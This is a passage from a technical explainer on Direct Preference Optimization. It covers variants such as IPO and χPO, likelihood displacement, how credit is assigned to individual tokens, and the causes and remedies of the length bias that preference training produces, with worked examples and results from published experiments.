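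A model that can't fit every margin also has to compromise, and the form of the loss determines how. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that DPO then approximates the tilted distribution by minimizing forward KL, while reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL. The DPO model would therefore spread over everything the target favours and also give probability to poor responses in between. Their method, EXO, draws several responses from the reference model and minimizes the reverse KL between two distributions over this sample, one based on the trained model's log-ratios and the other on the rewards. With enough samples, its updates point in the same direction as reinforcement learning's.

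### Unanimous preferences

If every labeler prefers the first response to the second, the log-odds are infinite and the loss has no minimum, so it keeps falling as the margin m grows. The gradient is weighted by σ(−m), which drops to 0.7% at a margin of 5 but never reaches zero, so further training widens the margin whatever the value of β. A larger β only reduces the log-ratio gap needed to reach a given margin. Bringing the loss on a pair down to 0.01 requires a margin of 4.6, which takes a log-ratio gap of 46 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1.

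According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), Azar and colleagues (2023) argued that DPO overfits near-deterministic preferences and in effect ignores the KL term. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, so it doesn't restrain the model before training reaches that solution.

If a dataset has only one label per pair, the labels for every pair are unanimous, even if a larger group of labelers would have split 73 to 27. In the three-response example, a single label preferring the first response to the second drives the second's probability towards zero. The first can keep any positive probability, however small, and the third gets the rest.

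Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents it as one case of a general objective, which maximizes the average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Here y comes from the trained model, y′ comes from a fixed comparison distribution, and τ plays the role of β. If Ψ turns probabilities into log-odds and Bradley–Terry holds, the optimum is the same as DPO's. IPO leaves the probability as it is, and this leads to the loss

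( h − 1/(2τ) )²

where h is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. For a single pair, averaging over labelers who disagree gives a minimum at h = (η − 1/2)/τ, which is finite even when η is 1:

| Labelers who prefer the first response | DPO's log-ratio gap, β = 0.1 | IPO's log-ratio gap, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73.1% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 29 | 4.5 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5 |

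If both responses in every pair are drawn independently from the comparison distribution, IPO's optimum is also a tilted distribution, where the reward is a response's win rate against the comparison distribution. This optimum exists for any preferences, including cyclic ones. Responses with equal win rates keep their reference odds. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the odds between two responses can't change from their reference odds by more than a factor of exp(1/τ).

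In a synthetic experiment with a few possible choices, Azar and colleagues found that DPO overfitted and IPO didn't. But IPO doesn't solve the problem of responses missing from the preference data. *Preference as Reward* points out that IPO's loss keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses near its reference value, but doesn't keep either probability near its reference value. In the three-response example, IPO gives a different ratio for the first two responses but still doesn't constrain the probability of the third.

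*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan, Xie and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty itself is too weak to prevent overfitting. If the data make a response look better than it is by ε, the tilted distribution wrongly multiplies its odds by exp(ε/β). Such errors are likely to be largest for responses with little data. The paper's method, χPO, adds a χ² divergence to the KL penalty. This divergence is the average of (u − 1)² under the reference model, where u is the trained model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. χPO replaces DPO's implicit reward, β log u, with β(u + log u), which requires changing one line of code.

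For large u, the new term makes a response's probability grow roughly in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. Suppose a response starts at u = 1 and its reward rises by 10β, with the normalizing constant held fixed. Then u rises to about 22,000 under DPO's formula but only to 8.8 under χPO's. Two responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds, even though the reweighting factor is no longer exp(r/β).

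Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs depends on how well the data cover one good policy, rather than every policy the model might become. This guarantee concerns the quality of the trained model when its data come from a suitable distribution. It doesn't determine the probability of a response that appears in no comparison, and χPO's loss still leaves the probability of the third response in the example undetermined. For small u, β(u + log u) is close to DPO's β log u, so a unanimous label still drives the rejected response's probability towards zero.

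### Credit for individual tokens

A preference label applies to a whole response, but training changes the probabilities of individual tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues use each token's log-ratio to measure the credit that DPO gives it. At the optimum, β times this log-ratio equals the token's optimal soft advantage, which is the change in soft value that the token causes plus any reward for the token itself.

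They also show that any language model is optimal for some reward function over tokens, and that DPO can represent the optimum for any such function. The reward of an individual token remains ambiguous because moving reward between tokens can leave the preferences and the optimal model unchanged. For example, a reward of 3 at the end of a response is equivalent to a reward of 1 after the first token and 2 at the end, provided every other response with that first token also has 1 subtracted from its later reward.

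The optimal soft advantages do not have this ambiguity, because a distribution over whole responses determines every next-token distribution and therefore every log-ratio. If DPO recovered the tilted distribution exactly, its token credits would be correct. In the A/B tree with β = 1, choosing A has a log-ratio of 0.03 and then choosing a2 has a log-ratio of 1.93, so almost all of the credit for the response belongs to its second token.

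A finite set of pairs fixes much less. Suppose the data compare only a2, with a reward of 3, and b, with a reward of 1. Labelers prefer a2 88.1% of the time. These three models all fit that preference perfectly:

| Model | Probability of A | Probability of a2 after A | a1 | a2 | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 0.517 | 0.691 | 0.160 | 0.357 | 0.483 |
| Changes only the first token | 0.881 | 0.100 | 0.793 | 0.088 | 0.119 |
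| Changes only the second token | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.131 | 0.369 | 0.500 |

The second model assigns all the credit to the first token. It writes a1, the worst response, 79% of the time, and its average reward is 0.38, compared with 0.65 for the reference model. Also comparing a1 with a2 would rule out this model. Both start with the token A, so the comparison fixes the probability of a2 after A at 0.691, and the comparison with b then fixes the probability of A.

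Rafailov and colleagues examined whether a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts assigned credit to tokens sensibly. In one example, they put the wrong salary and job level into a correct summary. The model's log-ratios changed mainly at the tokens with these errors. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a few examples, which they describe as qualitative.

They also tested a consequence of the theory, that if a DPO model is optimal, searching for its most likely continuation is equivalent to searching with the regularized reward and the soft value. Keeping five candidate continuations at a time instead of one raised the win rate on 256 test prompts by 10–15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

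### When the preferred response becomes less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred response often falls. The loss can still decrease as long as the probability of the rejected response falls further. Wills and colleagues measure accuracy by how often training moves the odds towards the preferred response. A model can score perfectly on this measure even if both responses in every pair become less likely.

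Some decline is normal even at the exact optimum. Rafailov and colleagues note that the average log-ratio over responses from the reference model equals minus the forward KL from the reference model to the trained one, so it must be negative once the models differ. In the three-response example, this average is −0.123 when the trained model matches the tilted distribution. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses first. If the reference model has learned the distribution of those responses, their average log-ratio must also fall. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped that first stage, the preferred responses' log-ratios stayed above zero.

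This explains why probability leaves the preferred responses but not where it goes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement and studied it in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to respond with one token to show whether it agreed. They first trained three models to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

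| Model | Trained preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

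The displacement is harmless in the third row, where the tokens that gain probability have the same meaning, but in the other rows some of the probability goes to tokens with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO, so a finite target for the margin doesn't prevent displacement.

Their explanation starts from how a network computes logits. The network represents the prefix as a vector and each token as another vector, and a token's logit is the inner product of the two. A DPO update moves the prefix vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In an invented one-dimensional example, let "No" be 1, "Never" be 2 and "Yes" be −1, with "No" preferred to "Never". The update direction is 1 − 2 = −1, so a step of size 1 changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and +1. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never",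 as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. This couldn't happen if each token's logit were a separate parameter, as in the second row of the three-response table.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES from the network's internal vectors for the two responses in a preference pair. They sorted pairs by this score, took subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and trained a model on each. The preferred responses' probabilities rose in training on the lowest-scoring pairs, but fell further the higher the scores in a subset were. Two other measures of similarity, including the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict the falls.

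They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and an automatic judge marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of requests, both responses were refusals, so most pairs contained no harmful response for training to make less likely. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test requests. Compliance was usually outside the pair, like the third response in the earlier example, and it became more likely because of how the network generalized.

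Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that directly rewards preferred responses did. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well.

### Holding the pair's total probability fixed

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, attribute displacement to the normalizer that cancels from the DPO loss. In their example, a reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only label prefers B to A. They describe the likelihoods of A and B both falling while C's stays the same, so the total drops below 1 and C's share of it rises. A language model can't do this because its token probabilities always add up to 1, so if A and B fall, C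 must rise. The underlying point still holds, since the loss doesn't fix the pair's total probability.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

λ ( log [ (π(y_w | x) + π(y_l | x)) / (π_ref(y_w | x) + π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )²

The penalty is zero when the pair's total probability equals its total under the reference model. In the three-response example, it selects the third row of the table, where the third response keeps its probability of 0.2. The penalty prevents runaway growth, but the distribution it selects usually isn't the tilted distribution. If the last two responses have equal rewards, the tilted distribution raises the total for the first two from 0.8 to 0.881, and the penalty discourages that increase.

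For real responses, Im and colleagues replace each response's probability in the penalty with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because the probability of a long response is tiny and very sensitive to length. They make the same change in the DPO loss and call the result N-DPO. But the sum of two geometric means isn't the probability of any event, so holding it fixed no longer holds the pair's total probability fixed.

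They compared N-DPO with DPO on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first two result columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last two give the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, in points relative to the starting model:

| Model | DPO win rate | N-DPO win rate | DPO benchmarks | N-DPO benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.80 | −0.98 |
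| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.25 | +3.04 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.58 | +0.72 |

The abstract reports a relative gain of more than 20% for Llama on AlpacaEval 2, but these figures give a gain of 15%. The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. When Im and colleagues kept the length-normalized loss but set λ to zero, win rates fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

They also found that a few tokens cause much of the displacement. With DPO on Mistral, about 5% of response tokens had log-ratios below −2 and accounted for about two-thirds of the net fall in log-probability. This may explain how a model can write better responses while its preferred training examples become less likely, since the probabilities of most tokens in those examples hardly change.

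On Llama, N-DPO kept the preferred responses at about their original likelihood and made the extreme tokens less extreme. On the other two models, the average token log-ratio was lower with N-DPO than with DPO (−0.48 vs. −0.30 for Mistral, −0.38 vs. −0.16 for OLMo), possibly because N-DPO used a learning rate about three times as high. The benchmark gains are fairly consistent, but the evidence that they come from reduced displacement is mixed.

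### Truncating the pairs

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different mismatch, between DPO's training objective and how models generate text. DPO weights every token's log-ratio equally, but a model writes from left to right, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the response. Training can therefore produce the right overall margin on a pair without making the model better at starting a good response. The paper's method, POET, truncates the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, then trains as usual.

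Comparing prefixes can provably lead to the same optimal model as comparing whole responses. At the optimum, β times the sum of the log-ratios up to a cut equals the soft value of the prefix minus that of the prompt. The right label for a pair of prefixes therefore depends on their soft values, which include what the model can still achieve after the cut. POET doesn't have these labels and reuses the labels for the complete responses.

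This is accurate only if the rest of the longer response hardly matters. In the A/B tree, b always follows B, so B is effectively a complete response. If we cut a2 to A but keep its label, the data imply that A is better than B by 2, but the true difference in soft value is only 0.07. Training on this pair produces the model that changes only the first token, which writes a1 79% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues tested how often the problem occurs. They cut the responses short, had a model complete them, and scored the results with a reward model. The original ranking stayed the same in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the data. They warn that POET may not suit tasks such as mathematics, where the final answer can determine which response is better.

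In chat experiments, the gains were large for models without earlier preference training. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.9% to 24.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 16.9% to 28.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the raw win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2% as responses became shorter. Training on safety preferences raised the Mistral model's rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 45.2% to 82.1%. This task suits the method because a refusal usually differs from a harmful answer in its first few words.

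Less reliable labels can reverse the gain. In one comparison, POET lowered the win rate by 2.8 points on data where 93.8% of rankings stayed the same after truncation, and raised it by 2.0 and 2.9 points where more than 98% did. This rate doesn't fully explain the difference, because the lowest rate, 91.4%, comes from the same kind of data that produced the largest gains.

The experiments also cast doubt on early tokens as the main reason for the improvement. On the Mistral model, a method that gives later tokens exponentially smaller weights raised the win rate only from 12.9% to 15.1%. SamPO, which offsets length differences by scoring a random subset of tokens without favoring early ones, reached 22.4%, close to POET's 24.7%. Cutting each response to half its length, which leaves the longer one longer, gave 17.2%. Most of POET's gain on this model therefore seems to come from comparing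 equal numbers of tokens.

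## Response length when log-ratios are summed

On the Mistral model, most of POET's gain seemed to come from comparing equal numbers of tokens. This suggests that DPO can go wrong when the two responses in a pair differ in length. DPO models also often write much longer responses than their reference models. To see whether the objective itself causes this extra length, we can calculate how long responses from the tilted distribution are.

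### The length distribution of the optimum

Group the responses to a prompt by their length L and add up their probabilities under the tilted distribution:

P*(L) = P_ref(L) × M(L) / Z, with M(L) = E_ref[ exp(r/β) | length L ]

P_ref(L) is the probability that the reference model writes a response of length L. If M(L) is the same for every length, the optimal model keeps the reference model's length distribution exactly.

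M(L) is an exponential average of rewards, so the optimal model can favour long responses even if their average reward is no higher. Suppose the reference model writes short and long responses equally often. Every short response earns 0.5, while half the long ones earn 1 and half earn 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal model writes a long response 98.7% of the time because it can choose the ones that earn 1. When rewards are 0 or 1, the distribution of lengths approaches that of the reference model's correct responses as β approaches zero. So if longer reasoning is more often correct, responses get longer even though length itself isn't rewarded.

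The KL penalty allows response length to change, but it is larger when the new length was rarer under the reference model. If the reference model exceeds 200 tokens 13% of the time, a model that always exceeds 200 tokens has a KL divergence of at least −log 0.13, or about 2 nats. At β = 0.1, that minimum is a penalty of only 0.2 units of reward.

### A model that stops at random

Suppose the reference model stops with probability 0.01 after each token, whatever it has written. Its responses average 100 tokens, not counting the end token. Let the reward be c per token and depend on nothing else. Under the reference model, each extra token multiplies the probability of a length by 0.99. Under the tilted distribution, it multiplies it by 0.99 exp(c/β). If this product is below 1, the optimal model also stops with a constant probability, and its mean length is

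1 / (1 − 0.99 exp(c/β))

At c/β = 0.005, the stopping probability falls from 0.01 to 0.00504 and the mean length nearly doubles to 198.5 tokens. The KL divergence from the original distribution is only 0.30 nats.

At c/β = −log 0.99, about 0.01005, the product reaches 1. Every length then has the same weight, so the sum of the weights is infinite and no optimum exists. Ruling out a stop after one token adds −log 0.99 nats of KL divergence, which lowers the objective by about 0.01005β. If the next token adds more reward than that, continuing always raises the objective.

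A cap on length restores the optimum. Suppose the software cuts off responses at 1,000 tokens, so that all longer responses now have exactly that length. With c = 0.0005, or 0.05 units of reward per 100 tokens, the optimum looks like this:

| β | Mean length without a cap | Mean length with the cap | Probability of hitting the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 111 | 111 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 199 | 195 | 0.3% |
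| 0.05 | 19,900 | 541 | 9% |
| 0.04 | No optimum | 752 | 21% |
| 0.01 | No optimum | 995 | 80% |

At β = 0.1, the cap on response length has little effect. When β is below the threshold, probability concentrates near the cap, so the cap largely determines the length. At β = 0.04, for example, raising the cap from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens would raise the mean length from 752 to about 9,670.

### Endless strings and the missing normalizer

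The stopping example shows the failure that Malladi warned about in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*. The appendix deriving DPO's optimum assumes that the normalizing constant is finite, but past the threshold it is infinite. Malladi cites evidence that the reward grows linearly with length for some models, so the example is less artificial than it looks.

Z can be infinite even though the reference model in the example always stops eventually, because long responses may not become rare quickly enough. Du and colleagues describe a small network that stops with probability 1/(t + 1) at position t. It also always stops eventually, but its chance of reaching length n falls only about as fast as 1/n. With this network as the reference model, any reward that grows linearly with length makes Z infinite, however large β is.

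*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a related result for heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. If the reward has such a distribution under the reference model, with a finite mean, then for any reward level and any positive KL divergence, some policy has a higher average reward and a smaller divergence. No value of β can then prevent the average reward from growing without limit. For light-tailed rewards, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward.

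Some recent papers state the missing conditions. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) assumes that Z(x) is finite for every prompt. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) also assumes that the average size of the reward under the tilted distribution is finite.

A developer cannot tell from the DPO loss whether these conditions hold, because Z cancels from it. The loss on a finite set of pairs can become small even when the labels imply a reward with no optimal model. The length of new responses then depends on how the network generalizes.

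### Whether summing favours long responses

Long outputs could come from labels that favour length, from training that extrapolates beyond its data, or from the way DPO sums log-ratios over tokens. Only the sum would make the bias inherent to DPO. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the sum does create this bias. They argue that because a longer response has more terms in its sum, DPO overestimates the reward gap when the preferred response is longer and underestimates it when it is shorter.

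At the exact optimum, a response's total log-ratio is r/β − log Z, whatever its length. If a 100-token response and a 300-token response to the same prompt have equal rewards, their total log-ratios are equal, and the per-token average is one third as large in magnitude for the longer one. If labelers split evenly between the two, DPO's expected loss on the pair is also lowest when the totals are equal.

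Before training converges, the number of terms can matter, but it doesn't always favour longer responses. Suppose one response has 300 tokens and the other has 100. If training has raised the log-probability of each token in the preferred response by 0.01 and lowered that of each token in the rejected one by the same amount, the gap in summed log-ratios is 4, whichever response is longer. If both responses have instead become less likely, as often happens in DPO, by 0.005 per preferred token and 0.02 per rejected token, the gap is 0.5 when the preferred response is longer and 5.5 when it is shorter. This is the reverse of what Lu and colleagues describe.

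The sum also need not grow in proportion to length. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, compared three chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters with their DPO versions and found that the KL divergence per token was largest near the start of a response and then declined. They attribute DPO's length bias to the preferred response being longer in most pairs.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives a different argument for an inherent bias. It differentiates the loss with respect to each response's probability and finds that the two derivatives are inversely proportional to those probabilities. Longer responses usually have much lower probabilities, so the paper concludes that DPO concentrates on them. But training adjusts the network's parameters, and a small change in a parameter alters a response's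 probability in proportion to that probability, which cancels the inverse proportionality. With respect to the log-probabilities, the two derivatives are always equal in size. A long response can still have a larger effect on the parameters because more tokens contribute to its gradient.

Raheja and Pochhi make the weaker claim that the DPO gradient encourages verbosity if preferred responses are systematically longer, which makes the data the cause.

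Lu and colleagues tested their claim on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, by taking two subsets of 27,000 pairs each. The preferred response was always longer in one and always shorter in the other. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each subset and on the full dataset, using DPO and their own method, SamPO. The table shows average scores on five knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks:

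| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO collapsed on the second subset but SamPO, trained on the same pairs, did not, so the form of the loss matters in training. But the subsets also differ in their labels. When the shorter response is always preferred, length alone predicts every label, and a model can lower the loss by favouring short responses. The experiment therefore can't show that DPO would favour length if length didn't predict the labels.

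### Labels that favour length

Annotators often prefer longer responses. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators, Ferrara and colleagues found that a response with at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). The skew toward longer responses can be stronger in pairs built from two models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs that label a larger model's response as better than a smaller model's. The preferred response was longer in about 82% of pairs from Qwen models and 87% from Gemma models, but in only 44% to 48% of pairs from OLMo 2 models.

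Automatic judges also differ in whether they prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), at least three of five language-model judges favoured expanded answers, while Claude slightly favoured the originals. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick a correct answer to a mathematics problem over an incorrect one. An older model picked the correct answer 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct answer was concise, with accuracies of 75% to 85%, compared with 56% to 71% when it was verbose.

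A slight preference for longer responses in the labels can greatly increase response length at the optimum. In the stopping example with β = 0.1, the mean length doubles if labelers prefer the longer of two responses 51.2% of the time when the responses differ by 100 tokens. If they prefer it 52.5% of the time and the reward keeps growing linearly with length, no optimum exists without a cap. So an optimal model can write much longer responses than any in its training data, even if the preferred responses there are only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

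The best-known evidence on response length comes from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024). They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in the dialogue data, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. The DPO models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data, and the responses were longer at smaller values of β. Park and colleagues see this as exploitation, since the increase is far larger than the difference between preferred and rejected responses. But if the labels contain a small reward for length, the tilted distribution could itself produce both such an increase and its dependence on β.

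Length also doesn't account for all of DPO's apparent benefit. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared Tulu 2 models with and without DPO, first on AlpacaEval and then against competing answers of similar length. DPO's gain in win rate fell from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 8.3 to 7.0 points for the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Extrapolation beyond the data

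Preference pairs with responses of up to 300 tokens don't establish whether a 1,000-token response would be even better. But a network that has learned to stop less often after every prefix will still produce responses that long.

Park and colleagues found signs of this in DPO's implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on responses the DPO models wrote. Sampling may cause some of that correlation, because when a model scores its own samples, the average log-ratio of the next token is never negative, so the total tends to grow with length. At the exact optimum, though, the totals would still match the rewards, so a strong correlation would mean that the implied reward grows with length.

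*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) repeated this regression for models of several sizes. Length explained more of the implicit reward in weaker models and in models trained to stay closer to the reference. The paper suggests that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features such as length. Summing over tokens does not easily explain, on its own, why stronger models would be less affected.

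Repeated training can compound the effect. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used a DPO model's implicit reward to label new pairs for another round of DPO. The winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. With a length term subtracted from the implicit reward, they were on average 21 characters shorter than the losing ones.

### Length penalties, down-sampling and LD-DPO

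Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, replaces the reward r with r − α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens. The derivation of DPO is otherwise unchanged, and the loss gains a term α(|y_w| − |y_l|) inside σ. The optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by exp((r − α|y|)/β). It passes the equal-reward test for the penalized reward, but responses with equal original reward are sure to keep their reference odds only if they have the same length. In the stopping example, the penalty changes c to c − α, so a large enough α restores a finite optimum.

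With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the penalty multiplies the odds of a response by exp(−10), or about 0.000045, for every extra 100 tokens, unless a higher reward compensates. Park and colleagues used this α on the dialogue data, where the models still wrote slightly longer responses than before DPO. Either the bias toward longer responses in the labels offset the penalty or training stopped far from the optimum.

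At the same β, the penalty shortened responses without a significant change in win rate. Standard DPO needed a larger β to produce responses of similar length, and at that length the penalized models' win rates were about 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. In a longer dialogue run, standard DPO nearly doubled response length within the first tenth of an epoch and reached its best win rate at that point. The penalized model kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, responses about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

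SamPO changes the sum by randomly sampling as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains and adding up only their log-ratios. On average, this multiplies the longer response's total by the shorter length divided by the longer, so SamPO is close to a form of length normalization and no longer targets the tilted distribution. Suppose a 100-token and a 300-token response have equal rewards and log-ratios that each sum to 3. The longer response's sampled log-ratios sum to 1 on average, so at β = 0.1 SamPO would predict a preference of about 55% for the shorter one.

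Liu and colleagues' method, LD-DPO, gives full weight to the tokens up to the length of the shorter response and a weight between 0 and 1 to the remaining tokens of the longer one. Setting this weight to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens, as POET does. In both SamPO and LD-DPO, the weight on a token depends on the other response in the pair, so neither method corresponds to a fixed set of penalty coefficients.

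The table gives average response lengths in tokens, with length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in brackets where the papers report them. The first four rows come from the papers that introduced SamPO and LD-DPO. The last two come from a 2026 replication by Ferrara and colleagues, which used MultiPref.

| Experiment | Before DPO | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Tulu 2 13B | 262 (10.0%) | 372 (15.0%) | 250 (13.4%) | 339 (17.6%) | – |
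| Lu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 421 (22.9%) | 422 (23.2%) | 377 (27.4%) | 375 (32.0%) | – |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Base | 167 (8.4%) | 235 (12.6%) | 155 (12.2%) | 200 (14.6%) | 144 (16.8%) |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326 (38.3%) | 393 (40.2%) | 318 (41.1%) | 368 (40.8%) | 308 (44.0%) |
| Ferrara and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 289 | 385 | 311 | 421 | – |
| Ferrara and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 310 | 378 | 317 | 383 | – |

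R-DPO shortened responses relative to DPO in every row. SamPO did so in the original experiments, but in the replication its responses were as long as DPO's or longer. In Lu and colleagues' own results with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, SamPO cut dialogue responses from 250 tokens to 113 but lengthened summaries from 54 to 70. It raised the win rate on both tasks.

LD-DPO had the best win rate in all six of Liu and colleagues' settings, with responses 8% to 38% shorter than DPO's. The comparison somewhat favours LD-DPO, because they tried ten values for its weight and only one for R-DPO's penalty. In their ablation on Llama 3 8B Instruct, reducing the weight of extra tokens only in preferred responses shortened outputs by 41 tokens, which makes sense if training on long preferred responses makes the model verbose. Reducing the weight only in rejected responses shortened outputs by 42 tokens,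 which is harder to explain because DPO makes those long responses less likely. One possible reason is that DPO also lowers the probability of a rejected response's end token, which could make the model less likely to stop. LD-DPO gives that token less weight when the rejected response is the longer one.

### How much length to remove

Because shorter responses aren't always better, Ferrara and colleagues also measured whether each method removed the bias or overshot. They compared how well the implicit reward predicted held-out labels on pairs with a large length difference and on other pairs. DPO's accuracy was higher on the pairs with a large length difference, by 13 points for the smaller model and about 9 for the larger one. With α = 0.005, R-DPO's accuracy was about 4 points lower on those pairs than on the others for both models, which they interpret as a new bias towards short responses.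 At the published value of α = 0.02, the smaller model's responses shrank to 138 tokens and used more Markdown formatting than DPO's.

BA-DPO adds a learned term for annotators' bias towards long responses to the reward gap in the loss, so that the model doesn't have to account for the whole preference. It removed 45% to 51% of the length that DPO had added and reduced the difference in accuracy to between 0 and 5 points.

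No method can learn from the labels alone how much of the preference for length is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that comparisons can show how annotators' biases differ, but not the average bias. If every annotator favours long responses by the same amount, the labels look the same as if long responses were better. A developer therefore has to decide how much to reward length, or let the starting point of training determine this, as BA-DPO does by default.

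Removing the reward for length can also strengthen other biases. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 units of reward per 100 tokens. The strongest penalty shortened responses, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. With β set to 0.02, the strongest penalty would divide a response's odds by about 55 for each extra token at the optimum of the standard objective, unless the reward model's score rose to compensate. A penalty this strong favors dropping hedges and qualifications along with padding. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one dataset, so a milder penalty might not have the same effect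 elsewhere.

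## Response length when log-ratios are averaged

Many developers deal with length by dividing each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, |y|. Length-normalized DPO has the loss

Loss = −E log σ( (β/|y_w|) log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − (β/|y_l|) log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

If both responses in a pair have the same length, averaging the log-ratios only rescales β. If their lengths differ, two responses with equal rewards should have equal log-ratios per token, whereas under ordinary DPO their total log-ratios should be equal.

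SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, also averages over tokens, but it leaves out the reference model and asks for a margin γ between the two responses:

Loss = −E log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

### Averaging in current training

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists length-normalized preference optimization as one of three post-training stages for a family of models that run on phones and laptops. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, used length-normalized DPO with β = 5 for a one-billion-parameter mathematics model. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss and β in an experiment with OLMo 2 7B. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) instead reports summing the log-probabilities without normalizing, with β = 0.5.

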